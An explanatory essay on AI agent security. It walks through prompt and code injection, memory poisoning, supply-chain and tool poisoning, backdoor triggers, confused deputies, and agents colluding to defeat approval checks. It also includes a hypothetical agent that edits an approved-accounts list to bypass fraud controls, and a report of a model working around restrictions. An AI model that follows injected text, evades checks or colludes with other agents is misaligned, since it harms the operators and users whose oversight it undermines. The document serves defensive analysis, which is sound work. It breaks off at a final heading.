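# Whether security and trustworthiness keep pace with the capability of AI agents

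## AI agents, and what securing and trusting them means

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools, with limited human direction. Like the model behind a chatbot, it takes in text and computes a likely continuation. A chatbot shows the continuation to a person, but in an agent, other software runs part of it as a command, so the model's output can change a file, send a message or move money.

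The word "agent" was in use before language models, and *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes two earlier kinds. Symbolic agents followed hand-written rules and failed in situations the rules did not cover. Reinforcement-learning agents learned a task by trial and error but carried little of what they learned over to the next task. An agent built on a language model needs little or no training for a new task, because its operator (the person or organisation that deploys it and sets its task and limits) can describe the task in ordinary words. This causes much of the security problem, because anyone else who can get text to the model can also try to give it a task.

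The definition of an AI agent is still unsettled. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, loosely defines an agent as a system that uses external tools to do goal-directed tasks for a user. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds requirements, including persistent objectives and operation under explicit human oversight and security policies. This stricter definition is awkward for assessing whether agents are secure, because it excludes systems that run without oversight.

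### The loop

An assistant that handles email for a small company might be able to read the inbox, send messages and make payments. The office manager asks it to pay the invoices that came in this week and let the suppliers know.

The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and instructions. It first combines the operator's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the manager's request into one text, the context. The model processes this text and produces a tool call, such as a search of the inbox for messages since Monday that contain "invoice". The model cannot access the inbox itself, so the harness checks the call against the operator's permissions, runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model then runs again on the longer text. It may produce a call to open one message, and on the next pass a call to make a payment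 using the amount and account number in that message. The harness makes the payment and adds the receipt to the context. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call, or until the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost.

Arunkumar and colleagues write the loop as a control problem in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings (a partially observable Markov decision process). The environment is in some state S, which here includes the mailbox, the bank account and whatever else the assistant can affect. The agent receives an observation O of part of S. It updates its memory M using the old memory, the new observation, its previous plan and the feedback on its previous action. The model then draws a plan Z from a probability distribution P(Z | M, O), and an action A from a distribution that depends on Z and M. The action changes S, and the next observation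 reflects some of the change.

Because the plan and the action are random draws, the same inbox can lead to different behaviour on different days. Every observation feeds into memory, so a stranger's email that the assistant opens at step three can influence what it does at step thirty.

### Where an agent gets its powers

A model on its own produces text. The assistant can pay an invoice because the operator has given its harness credentials, such as passwords and keys, that the mail service and the bank accept. Access to files lets it read contracts and price lists. A network connection lets it open the links in a message and send data out. Memory that lasts between sessions lets it reuse a supplier's account number next month, even if the number was wrong. If it can hand work to other agents, such as a bookkeeping agent run by the accountant, it gains some of their powers too.

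An agent's connections to tools and data largely determine how much damage a failure can do. The Frontier Model Forum judges a tool's risk by what data it can reach, what it can change and whether it can communicate outside set boundaries. The same successful attack may do little if the agent has narrow permissions, but may leak data or alter systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials.

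Operators increasingly connect agents to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that the AI developer Anthropic published in November 2024. A service that follows the protocol lists its tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes, and any harness that also follows it can use them. Before that, developers tended to write a separate connector for each pairing. Arunkumar and colleagues also see a security benefit, because an operator can keep a list of permitted tools and a log of calls at the one point that all the traffic passes through. Operators don't have to use these controls, however, and the Frontier Model Forum cautions that how secure they are depends on how carefully people implement them. A common connector also makes it easier to plug in a tool that nobody has checked.

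The model receives everything these connections bring in, including the body of a stranger's email, in the same sequence of text as the operator's rules, the manager's request and the tool descriptions. Harnesses mark where each piece came from, and some developers train their models to put the operator's instructions above those of third parties when they conflict. But this training only gives the model a learned tendency to rank its sources, so text in an email can still act as an instruction.

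### Prompt injection and code injection

Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker puts instructions in text that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The user doesn't have to do anything wrong for this to work. This is indirect prompt injection, because the agent retrieves the material containing the hostile text. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in. The Forum points out that the email attack works only if the agent reads untrusted messages, has access to private ones and can send mail out.

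Qi and colleagues cite a similar case in a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents. Because of a flaw called EchoLeak, a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The flaw is now patched. A reported vulnerability is good evidence that an attack was possible, but we can infer little from it about how often anyone carried one out.

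Code injection is the older attack, in which a program wrongly executes input as code. Suppose the assistant's harness saves attachments by pasting the file name into a command line. An attacker sends a file whose name contains a command separator followed by an instruction to delete the mail archive, and the computer runs both the save command and the deletion. This can happen even if the language model makes no mistake. Programmers can prevent it by passing the file name to the system in a separate slot, which the system never interprets as a command. Nobody has found an equally clean way to separate data from instructions inside a language model's context, where the text of an invoice has to influence the model for the assistant to be useful. The two attacks can also combine. A compromised tool can run hostile code and return hostile text in the same reply, and hostile text can lead an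 agent that writes its own programs to write a harmful one.

Researchers usually measure resistance to such attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. If testers send the assistant 200 hostile emails and it forwards private mail in response to six of them, the rate is 3%. The rate depends heavily on what the testers count as an attempt and on how hard they try. Emails copied from an old collection will succeed less often than emails that a skilled attacker rewrites after every failure. Even at a 3% rate, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 78% chance (1 − 0.97^50) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the true figure could be well above or below that. An assistant that ignored all email would score 0%, so the rate means little without a measure of how much useful work the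 agent still does.

### Security, reliability, safety and trustworthiness

A low attack success rate is evidence of security, which is how well a system holds its intended properties against someone trying to break them. It does not show how reliable the assistant is, meaning how consistently, robustly and predictably it behaves when nobody is attacking it. An assistant could pay a thousand genuine invoices correctly and then give an attacker control of the inbox after the first hostile email, which would make it reliable but insecure. Another might be able to pay only accounts on the finance director's list and write only to colleagues. An attacker would have little to gain from it, but it might still be unreliable, for example by paying the same invoice twice every few weeks.

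Safety concerns harm from any cause. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to pay the overdue invoices, and it pays them all correctly, but from the account that holds next week's wages. No attacker is involved, and the assistant would do the same every time. The harm comes from a request that left out something the manager took for granted. An assistant that can only read invoices, and overlooks half of them, is unreliable but fairly safe, because a person still makes the payments and can catch the omissions. Usage of these terms varies. The Frontier Model Forum counts accidental harm to users, as well as attacks, under agent security, but treats criminals' use of agents to attack others as a separate problem.

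Trustworthiness is the degree to which evidence justifies relying on an agent for a given task with given powers. The assistant might be secure, reliable and safe, but if its operator has no tests or records to show it, giving it control of the company's bank account would be a gamble, even if it turned out well. The evidence also has to match the task. Six months of well-drafted replies may justify letting the assistant send routine messages unreviewed, but they are almost no evidence that it can handle payments safely.

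Qi and colleagues use "trustworthiness" more broadly, to also cover properties such as privacy, fairness and accountability. Their broader use highlights that these properties can conflict. Giving an agent more memory makes it more effective but puts more private data at risk. Explanations of an agent's actions make it easier to audit, but unfaithful explanations lead people to trust it more than they should.

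### How fast capability has grown

The most widely used measure of growth in what agents can do is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs each agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In its simplest form the curve is P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which P is one half. The time horizon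 measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can run unattended, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors introduced the measure, the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, was around 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. METR later put GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, because the models fail too few of them. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that even the enlarged suite contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. A curve fitted almost entirely to successes gives a poor estimate of the task length at which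 success drops to half.

By then the doubling time had shortened to about four months, the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Seven-month doublings multiply the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, four-month doublings by 8. METR published new results on 20 November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's account of them: GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about a human work week, and the doubling time is now 3.6 months. Those two numbers come at third hand and deserve some caution, although they fit the earlier trend. A different yardstick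 points the same way for one company. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing seem more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,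 refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A more serious objection is that the tasks are unlike most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real work inside those companies are far shorter, and that OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. OpenAI also report a gap of this kind. METR say much the same about their original suite: the tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. In the November tests, METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful,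 according to Newsroom America, who also report that Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on such work. The two statements are hard to reconcile from the summary alone, but both suggest that models' judgment is well behind their coding.

This unevenness is worrying for security. Breaking into a computer system has a checkable result, so an agent's ability to do damage may be growing at roughly METR's rate, while the judgment it would need to notice a suspicious invoice grows more slowly. The choice of 50% also matters, because an assistant that makes payments must be far more reliable than that. If β in the curve above were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of 4 hours at 80% and about 10 minutes at 99%. METR do not publish a 99% figure because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

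If the horizon doubles every four months, an assistant that can manage half a day's work this year would manage most of a working week next year, and its operator would have reason to connect it to more accounts. We cannot tell from the horizon whether the attack success rate, the frequency of double payments or the largest loss that the company could not reverse has to fall as capability grows, or whether it has to fall eightfold in a year, faster or hardly at all.

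## Why more capable agents need stronger safeguards

The simplest guiding principle, which Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards AI-45° Law*, is that safeguards should improve as fast as capability does. They plot capability on one axis and safety on the other, and argue that development should stay near the 45° line, with some flexibility. They think AI is currently far below it. But the two axes have no common unit, so nobody knows how much safety should accompany one doubling of the time horizon. This gives operators little practical guidance. It is more useful to ask how greater capability changes the risk.

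More capable agents need stronger safeguards for three reasons. They can take on longer tasks, which involve more actions and therefore more chances to fail. Their operators have reason to give them wider powers, which make each failure more harmful. They, and attackers who use similar models, can also find weaknesses in safeguards that weaker agents or attackers would miss.

### Longer tasks

Suppose that each action has the same small chance p of causing a serious violation, such as sending a private contract to a stranger, and that the actions are independent. The chance of completing n actions without a violation is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1%, that chance is 9.5% over 100 actions and 63% over 1,000. Keeping it to 1% over 1,000 actions requires a p of about 0.001%, a hundred times lower.

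When the risk is small, the formula is close to n × p. If the number of actions per task kept pace with a time horizon that doubles every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year, and p would have to fall about eightfold to keep the risk per task constant. Most use has grown far more slowly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) nearly doubled in about three months, to over 45 minutes, but the median stayed at around 45 seconds.

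Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same mathematics to ordinary task failures. He found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fits METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve does. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. In this model, the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. If they double every four months, the lag is about two years.

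Later work cast doubt on the constant rate. Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve with an extra parameter, k, which is below 1 if the chance of failure per minute falls as a task goes on and above 1 if it rises. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Hamilton's estimates of k for the leading models were between 0.6 and 0.9. Ord then withdrew his constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. If violations follow the same pattern, keeping the overall chance of a violation the same on tasks eight times as long requires the chance at each point to fall by a factor of 8^k, or between 3.5 and 6.5.

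Zhao proves that such curves can't show whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 0.1% chance of failure per action and the other half carry 2%. The agent completes 52% of tasks over 100 actions and 42% over 200. If every task had the same constant failure rate, the second figure would be 27% (52% squared). It is higher because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by then, while most of the easy ones haven't. The agent therefore appears to get safer as it goes along, although its failure rate stays constant within each task.

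Zhao's solution is to run each task more than once. If the chance of failure stays constant during a task, two runs of it should both succeed as often as one run of a task twice as long. For five leading models in METR's earlier data, both runs succeeded more often than that. This suggests that the chance of failure rises during a task, which would make the required improvement more than eightfold. But the result depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, and in a later METR release it changes with how METR obtained its figures for how long the tasks take humans. Eightfold is a reasonable working figure, but the true figure could be higher or lower.

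### Clustered errors and corrected errors

Assuming that an agent's errors are independent is harder to defend than assuming a constant error rate, because mistakes stay in the agent's context and influence what it does next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of failures on three sets of agent tasks resembled an agent repeating its own earlier mistakes, though judging which steps were mistaken was partly subjective. *World Model Science* (2026) also reports errors that are correlated in time and form cascades of limited size.

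When violations cluster, fewer tasks contain any, but the affected tasks contain more. If an agent takes 1,000 actions per task and 0.1% of actions are violations, a task contains one violation on average. If violations come in clusters of ten, a cluster starts only once in 10,000 actions, and the chance of at least one violation in a task falls from 63% to 9.5%. The affected tasks then contain about ten violations each. For example, an email assistant that saves a fraudster's account number as a supplier's may pay the fraudster every month until somebody notices.

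Clustered errors also make it less effective to have one agent check another. If two agents each miss 1% of bad payments and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1 bad payment in 10,000. But *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents that shared a model tended to fail together, so multiplying their error rates greatly underestimates how often both fail.

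Some violations do no lasting harm because the agent, the harness or a person corrects them in time. If r is the share of violations corrected this way, the chance that an action causes an uncorrected violation is p × (1 − r). If p stays the same and the number of actions grows eightfold, r would have to rise from 90% to 98.75% to keep the expected number of uncorrected violations constant.

It is unclear how much of this correction agents can do themselves. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than an older one, which tended to repeat failed actions. Even so, the tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than those they could complete with 50% reliability. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by re-examining it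 without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. In one comparison it describes, GPT-3.5 got 66% of answers right and corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest model got 94% right and corrected only 16.7%. One possible reason is that a strong model's remaining errors are the ones it is least able to recognize. Agents often get outside feedback, such as a failed software test or a rejected payment, but an assistant that sends a contract to the wrong customer may get no error message.

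Some of an agent's actions cannot be undone. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 1,000 actions would contain about eight irreversible ones, and a person can review eight actions far more easily than 1,000. The low rate is encouraging, but Anthropic relied on its own model to classify the calls, and nearly half of them came from software engineering, where undoing a change is often easy. Reviewing only the irreversible actions could also miss a call that helps expose a file just by reading it.

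### Wider powers

In *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security*, Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that responds to computer-security incidents. An older version only flagged anomalies, and a person decided what to do. An agent can open tickets, search logs and start repairs, so if it misreads a log, it might disconnect a healthy server. They argue that each stage of automation adds risk, and that risk rises steeply when a system moves from prediction to action. Their chart of this increase is an illustration and does not show measured data.

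A more open environment gives attackers more ways to reach an agent, and more tools let them do more once they get in, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*. These effects multiply, so if a new connection doubles both the chance that hostile text takes control of the agent and the amount the attacker can then steal, the expected loss quadruples. Many connections are available. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 10,000 public servers for the Model Context Protocol.

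Human review tends to decrease as agents take on more. In Anthropic's data, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they may be supervising differently rather than less. Relying on interruptions works better for coding than for payments, where a person has to step in before the money is sent.

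### Greater skill

A safeguard that stops one agent can fail against a more skilled one. Suppose the email assistant can pay only the accounts on an approved list, and a supplier has just switched banks. A weak agent tries the payment, fails and reports the problem. A stronger agent may discover that the list is a spreadsheet it can edit, add the new account and make the payment. It has done what the manager wanted, but it has bypassed the company's protection against fraud.

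In its April 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, meaning that its behaviour came closest to what Anthropic intended. Anthropic also warned that people use the model more autonomously than any earlier one, that its skill in software and cybersecurity makes it better at working around restrictions, and that it sometimes takes worrying actions to get past obstacles to a task. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes an analogy from Anthropic's system card for the model, in which a careful, experienced mountain guide can put clients in more danger than a careless novice by taking them on harder climbs.

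Attackers also become more skilled. They used to have to choose between sending a crude message to thousands of people and researching a convincing one for a single victim. Zhang and colleagues argue that cheap models remove much of this trade-off. The email assistant can therefore become more likely to commit a violation even if its operator changes nothing.

### Expected harm

The expected harm from agents in a year is:

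H = N × n × p × (1 − r) × L

N is the number of tasks they do in the year, n is the number of actions per task, and L is the average loss from an uncorrected violation. Unlike the formula for at least one violation, this one also works when errors cluster instead of occurring independently, because averages still add up. The table uses invented cases to show how far p × (1 − r), the chance of an uncorrected violation per action, would have to fall to keep H constant.

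| Change in how the company uses its agent | Actions per task | Number of tasks | Loss per violation | Required fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better model does the same work | same | same | same | none |
| Eight short tasks become one long task | ×8 | ÷8 | same | none |
| Each task becomes eight times as long | ×8 | same | same | 8-fold |
| A higher payment limit raises losses | same | same | ×20 | 20-fold |
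| Longer tasks, more of them, wider powers | ×8 | ×2 | ×10 | 160-fold |

Merging short tasks into long ones requires no improvement because the total number of actions stays the same. The eightfold requirement therefore applies when agents do more work in total, or when a single violation ruins the whole task. Merging still has a drawback if a person who used to check the result of each short task now checks only once, because r will probably fall.

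How much safeguards must improve as an agent becomes more capable depends on its autonomy (how much it does without review) and its reach (how much it can affect). The operator has considerable control over both. The same model might need no better safeguards to draft letters but much better ones to run the accounts. Keeping expected harm (H) constant is also a choice, and a company might accept a higher H if the agent's work became much more valuable.

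An average loss can hide the worst cases. A hundred losses of £100 total the same as one loss of £10,000, but the single loss could close a small business. Many companies also run the same model, so a hostile email that works on one assistant may work on thousands of others the same day. It makes sense to cap the largest possible loss as well as reduce the average.

### What trustworthiness would require

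Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence gathered under those conditions. For an agent, trustworthiness would require at least the following:

- The agent stays in scope. The email assistant pays invoices and does not edit the list of approved accounts. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) asks for delegated scope, authenticated credentials and duties to the person the agent acts for. Logs of attempted actions, including those the harness blocked, would provide evidence.
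- Its inputs and memory keep their integrity. Abuadbba and colleagues describe a false memory entry that labels a type of security alert as always harmless, which leads an agent to suppress genuine warnings. Testers can plant false entries and see whether the agent acts on them.
- It fails predictably. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when an agent recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and asks a person. Repeated runs of the same task show how much its behaviour varies.
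- Somebody is accountable for each action. An outsider should be able to trace a bad payment from the log to the instruction behind it and the person responsible.
- People can reverse its actions, or must approve them first if they can't. A company can test this by deleting a copy of its mail archive and trying to restore it.

The lower the acceptable chance of a violation per action, the harder it is to collect evidence that an agent meets the limit. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 1 in 100,000, an operator needs about 300,000 independent actions in a row without a violation. For a limit one-eighth as high, the operator needs about 2.4 million. Pan and colleagues add that this evidence can stop being valid when the operator changes the model, the prompt or a tool, so an operator that adopts a new model every few months could have to keep restarting the count. They recommend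 specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted program, with controls that the agent cannot waive.

### Better models or narrower powers

Some of this effort would be unnecessary if greater capability also made models more trustworthy. This is plausible, because a model that understands its instructions better should misread them less often. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection.

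The improvement is uneven, however. The same card puts Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Claude Mythos* that a capable model has both the incentive and the ability to look aligned even if it isn't. The by-product argument also holds only if p falls faster than the other terms in H grow. That is harder to achieve because a falling p encourages operators to give agents more work and more powers.

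Limiting an agent's powers reduces L directly. If an agent can do almost no damage, its error rate hardly matters. Some designs come with proofs that certain actions are impossible. Abuadbba and colleagues argue that securing tools and environments is necessary but not sufficient, because agents can also do harm through false beliefs and through what they pass to one another. For example, an assistant that can pay only one supplier, up to £500, can still pay for goods that never arrived. Narrow powers also rule out much of the work operators want agents to do. They are probably the best protection for a narrow job, but they help less when the agent's value comes from working across many systems.

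### The dispute over full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should not build some agents at all. They describe five levels of control that a model can have over a program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program. At the third, it chooses tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

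Below the highest level of autonomy, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code can create breaches that its developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products, research and news coverage, and concluded that risks to safety, security and privacy grow with autonomy. For instance, an agent with access to its owner's bank account for shopping could also empty the account. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy and defend semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control. They also cite a 1980 false alarm in which computers reported over 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People discovered the error only by comparing separate warning systems.

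The argument relies on examples and classification, and does not estimate how often harm occurs. It also defines a fully autonomous agent inconsistently. In the text, such an agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", but in the table of levels it only has to write and run code. The table's definition would cover ordinary coding agents that work inside strict permissions. The text's definition covers only agents that nobody has effectively confined, and the case against building those is much stronger.

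Several papers disagree with Mitchell and colleagues less than they seem to. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* answers them by defending agents that act within delegated scope, which Mitchell and colleagues might well call semi-autonomous. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) treats full autonomy as premature and argues that systems combining people and agents should come first. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) discusses a different kind of autonomy, an agent's freedom to change its own objectives, and doubts that it is worth the risk.

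*Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that people cannot expect near-total control of powerful general agents, even in principle, and that the best they can hope for is behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone. That might be a reason to accept imperfect agents or a reason not to build them, depending largely on what "almost always" means. If 99.9% of an agent's actions are acceptable and the rest are serious violations, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 independent actions is 63%.

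## Threats that need no injected prompt or code

If a model obeyed only its operator and its user, and its harness never executed data as code, prompt injection and code injection would both fail. The agent could still pay the wrong supplier, leak a private file or delete a database.

A fault could start in an agent's stored information, the components it depends on, its permissions, its dealings with other agents, its own choices or the people who use it. Operators often use input filters to screen what an agent reads for hostile text, but many of these faults involve none. Knowing where a fault starts therefore helps operators choose a defence that could work.

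### Stored content

Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile content in what an agent stores and later consults. Suppose a stranger posing as a supplier mentions in an email that the company pays for printing on dispatch, before the goods arrive. The company's email assistant summarises the conversation and saves this as a fact. When a printing invoice comes in six weeks later, the assistant finds the payment terms in its memory and pays for goods that nobody sent.

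A filter could catch this attack when the assistant reads the email or when the payment is due, but it will probably miss it both times. The email contains no instruction, and its claim is true of many companies, so the filter would need this company's terms to detect that the claim is false. When the payment is due, the claim comes from the assistant's own notes. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a review of 66 studies, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) warn that agents can retrieve poisoned content as trusted evidence and reuse it many times. The same attack works on a knowledge base (a collection of documents that the agent searches) if outsiders can add to it.

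If the stranger had written "always pay printing invoices on dispatch", the attack would be a delayed prompt injection. Real attacks can combine instructions with false facts. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes one on Google's Gemini in which planted text alters both the facts and the instructions that the model retrieves weeks later. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mostafavi (2026) treats any untrusted text an agent retrieves as executable code. This is a reasonable warning, but it obscures the fact that instructions and false facts need different defences. Training a model to ignore instructions in its notes could block the delayed injection but not the false payment terms, because the assistant is supposed to use facts about suppliers. To catch false terms, the harness would have to record where each note came from, and somebody would have to check important notes against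 the contract.

Recovery is also difficult. Agents summarise, merge and rewrite their notes, so one falsehood can end up in many of them, and restoring an old backup also erases anything useful the agent has learned since. If the accountant's bookkeeping agent shares the memory, it can act on the false terms without having read the email. Sotiropoulos adds that developers increasingly adapt agents through memory instead of retraining them, so some risks of retraining move from a controlled process to a live system.

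### The supply chain

An agent depends on parts that other people make, including its model, software packages, tools, and skills (bundles of instructions and scripts for a particular job). In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker tampers with one of these parts or publishes a malicious one for operators to install. For example, the company might add a currency-conversion tool that works properly for three months. Its developer then sells it, and the new owner releases an update that copies every invoice to an outside server and gives slightly wrong rates for one payee.

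Security researchers call a harmful change to a trusted tool a rug pull. It isn't code injection, because the computer runs the new code as part of a tool the operator installed. If the changed tool returns a wrong rate, a filter cannot distinguish it from the right one without a second source, since both are only numbers. Baek and colleagues argue that operators should keep checking components after installation, because a harmless first version is little guarantee that the next will be harmless.

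Attackers can also register a tool that impersonates a trusted one, or tamper with the model so that it misbehaves only when a particular phrase or situation appears. Tests that don't include that trigger will miss the tampering. Conventional software has similar problems, but its developers usually choose the components in advance. Some agents load tools or contact other agents while they work, so they can use a component before anyone has reviewed it.

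In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description or output. The attack arrives through the supply chain but works as prompt injection. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a tool for GitHub, a site where developers store code, returns output that suggests further actions, and the agent carries them out with its own credentials. The MCPTox benchmark tests agents against 1,348 malicious cases of this general kind, using 353 real tools. An agent that resisted all of them could still trust incorrect data, such as a wrong exchange rate.

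### Identity and delegation

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate powers that is led to use them for someone who lacks them. Suppose an intern asks the email assistant for last year's payroll summary. The intern's account cannot open the file, but the assistant's can, so the assistant sends it. The request is ordinary and may be innocent. The file server confirms that the assistant's credentials are valid, but nothing checks whether the intern is allowed to see the file.

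Prompt injection often exploits the same weakness, except that the request comes from a stranger's email instead of the intern. A harness that checked whose request the agent was carrying out would therefore help against both.

Agents can also pick up each other's credentials. In Sotiropoulos's example, a coding assistant holds a GitHub access token with broad permissions. When it hands a task to a coordinating agent that should have fewer permissions, the token leaks to that agent too. An attacker then sends a request to the coordinating agent, which uses the token to make a private code repository public or delete it.

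Privileges also tend to accumulate. The manager might give the assistant access to the calendar in January, to the personnel folder in March for a single letter, and to a supplier's website in May, and never withdraw any of it. Each decision was sensible, but the assistant can now read a salary and send it to a supplier. Baek and colleagues warn that individually permitted actions can combine into one that is not permitted. Five tools can be paired in 10 ways and twenty tools in 190, so checking tools one at a time misses more combinations as an agent gains tools.

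Delegation also makes it harder to tell who is responsible. If the manager instructs the assistant, the assistant instructs the accountant's agent, and that agent instructs a payment service, the service's log may record only the accountant's agent. If each agent rewrote the request, nobody may be able to show whether the manager asked for £400 or £4,000.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, recommends limiting an agent's permissions to one task and a fixed time, giving each agent its own identity, and requiring authorisation for every action. According to Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, organisations are likely to find this advice hard to follow because they already struggle to manage permissions for human staff. If people authorise each action, the company also loses much of the time the agent was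 meant to save.

### Interaction between agents

Errors can spread between agents without any attacker. Sotiropoulos describes a group of agents that defends a company's network. One agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack and raises an alert. The others accept the alert, follow their procedures and isolate parts of the network, which takes the company's own systems offline. Filtering outside messages doesn't help, because the false alert comes from within the group and the other agents' job is to act on alerts.

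An attacker can exploit this trust by compromising one agent and having it pass hostile content to others. How far the attack spreads depends on how many others each compromised agent compromises on average. If each contacts three others and half of them comply, the average is 1.5, and the tenth round alone adds about 58 agents. If only a quarter comply, the average is 0.75 and the attack dies out. A moderate gain in resistance, or a limit on how many messages an agent can forward, could therefore stop an attack that would otherwise keep spreading.

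Agents collude when they coordinate to get around a control or mislead others. Suppose two agents must approve each payment, and the company scores both on how quickly they clear invoices. Each might learn to approve whatever the other submits, and no single approval would look suspicious. Collusion, like the shared errors of agents that run the same model, makes a second approval a much weaker check than the company expects.

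No way of connecting agents is known to be safest against every attack. Baek and colleagues compare two experiments in which researchers varied how agents were connected. Agents arranged in a chain were particularly vulnerable when an attacker intercepted and altered messages, but chains were among the arrangements that leaked the least when one agent tried to extract personal data from another. The experiments measured different harms, so both results could be right.

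### Microsoft's test of a network

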